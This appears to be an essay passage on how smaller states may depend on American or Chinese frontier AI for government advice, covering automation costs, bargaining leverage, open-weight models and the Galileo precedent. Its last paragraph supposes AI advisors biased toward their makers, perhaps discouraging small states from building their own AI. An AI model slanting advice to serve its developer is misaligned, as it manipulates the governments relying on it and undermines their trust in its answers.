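Most countries do not make frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and they could remain dependent on those that do even if no single power ever dominates. The United States and China might stay closely matched for fifty years while a hundred other governments relied on one or the other for AI advice.

Some states would also automate later than others. In a technical note, the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving models catch-up growth by assuming that a business automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Suppose a machine does a task for $20 today and this cost halves every two years. A country where people do it for $20 can automate it now, while one where they do it for $5 will wait four years. Poorer countries could therefore fall further behind at first, even with access to the same machines. The rule matters less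 for strategic advice, because a cabinet needs little computing power to use an advisor.

A state that relies on another country for AI advice has to give up less if it has a good alternative. Suppose an advisor is worth 10 units a year to it. If only one country supplies such advisors, that country can demand almost 10 in return, perhaps as votes at the United Nations or access to a port. If there is a free open-weight model worth 8, the supplier can demand only about 2. Open-weight models therefore protect small states even when they are not the best models. If developers stopped releasing them, or if they fell years behind the best models instead of months, the supplier could demand more.

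A state can end its dependence on another's technology, but usually only if it has money. The European Union spent about €10 billion on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on America's GPS, and began offering services in 2016. Most countries could not have afforded this. A group of them could more easily adapt and test an open-weight advisor together, because the developer would already have paid for the expensive training.

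Governments that bought their advice could also put the same question to an American and a Chinese model. If the answers differed, one might be biased towards its maker. This check would fail if both makers wanted the same thing, such as to discourage smaller states from building their own AI.
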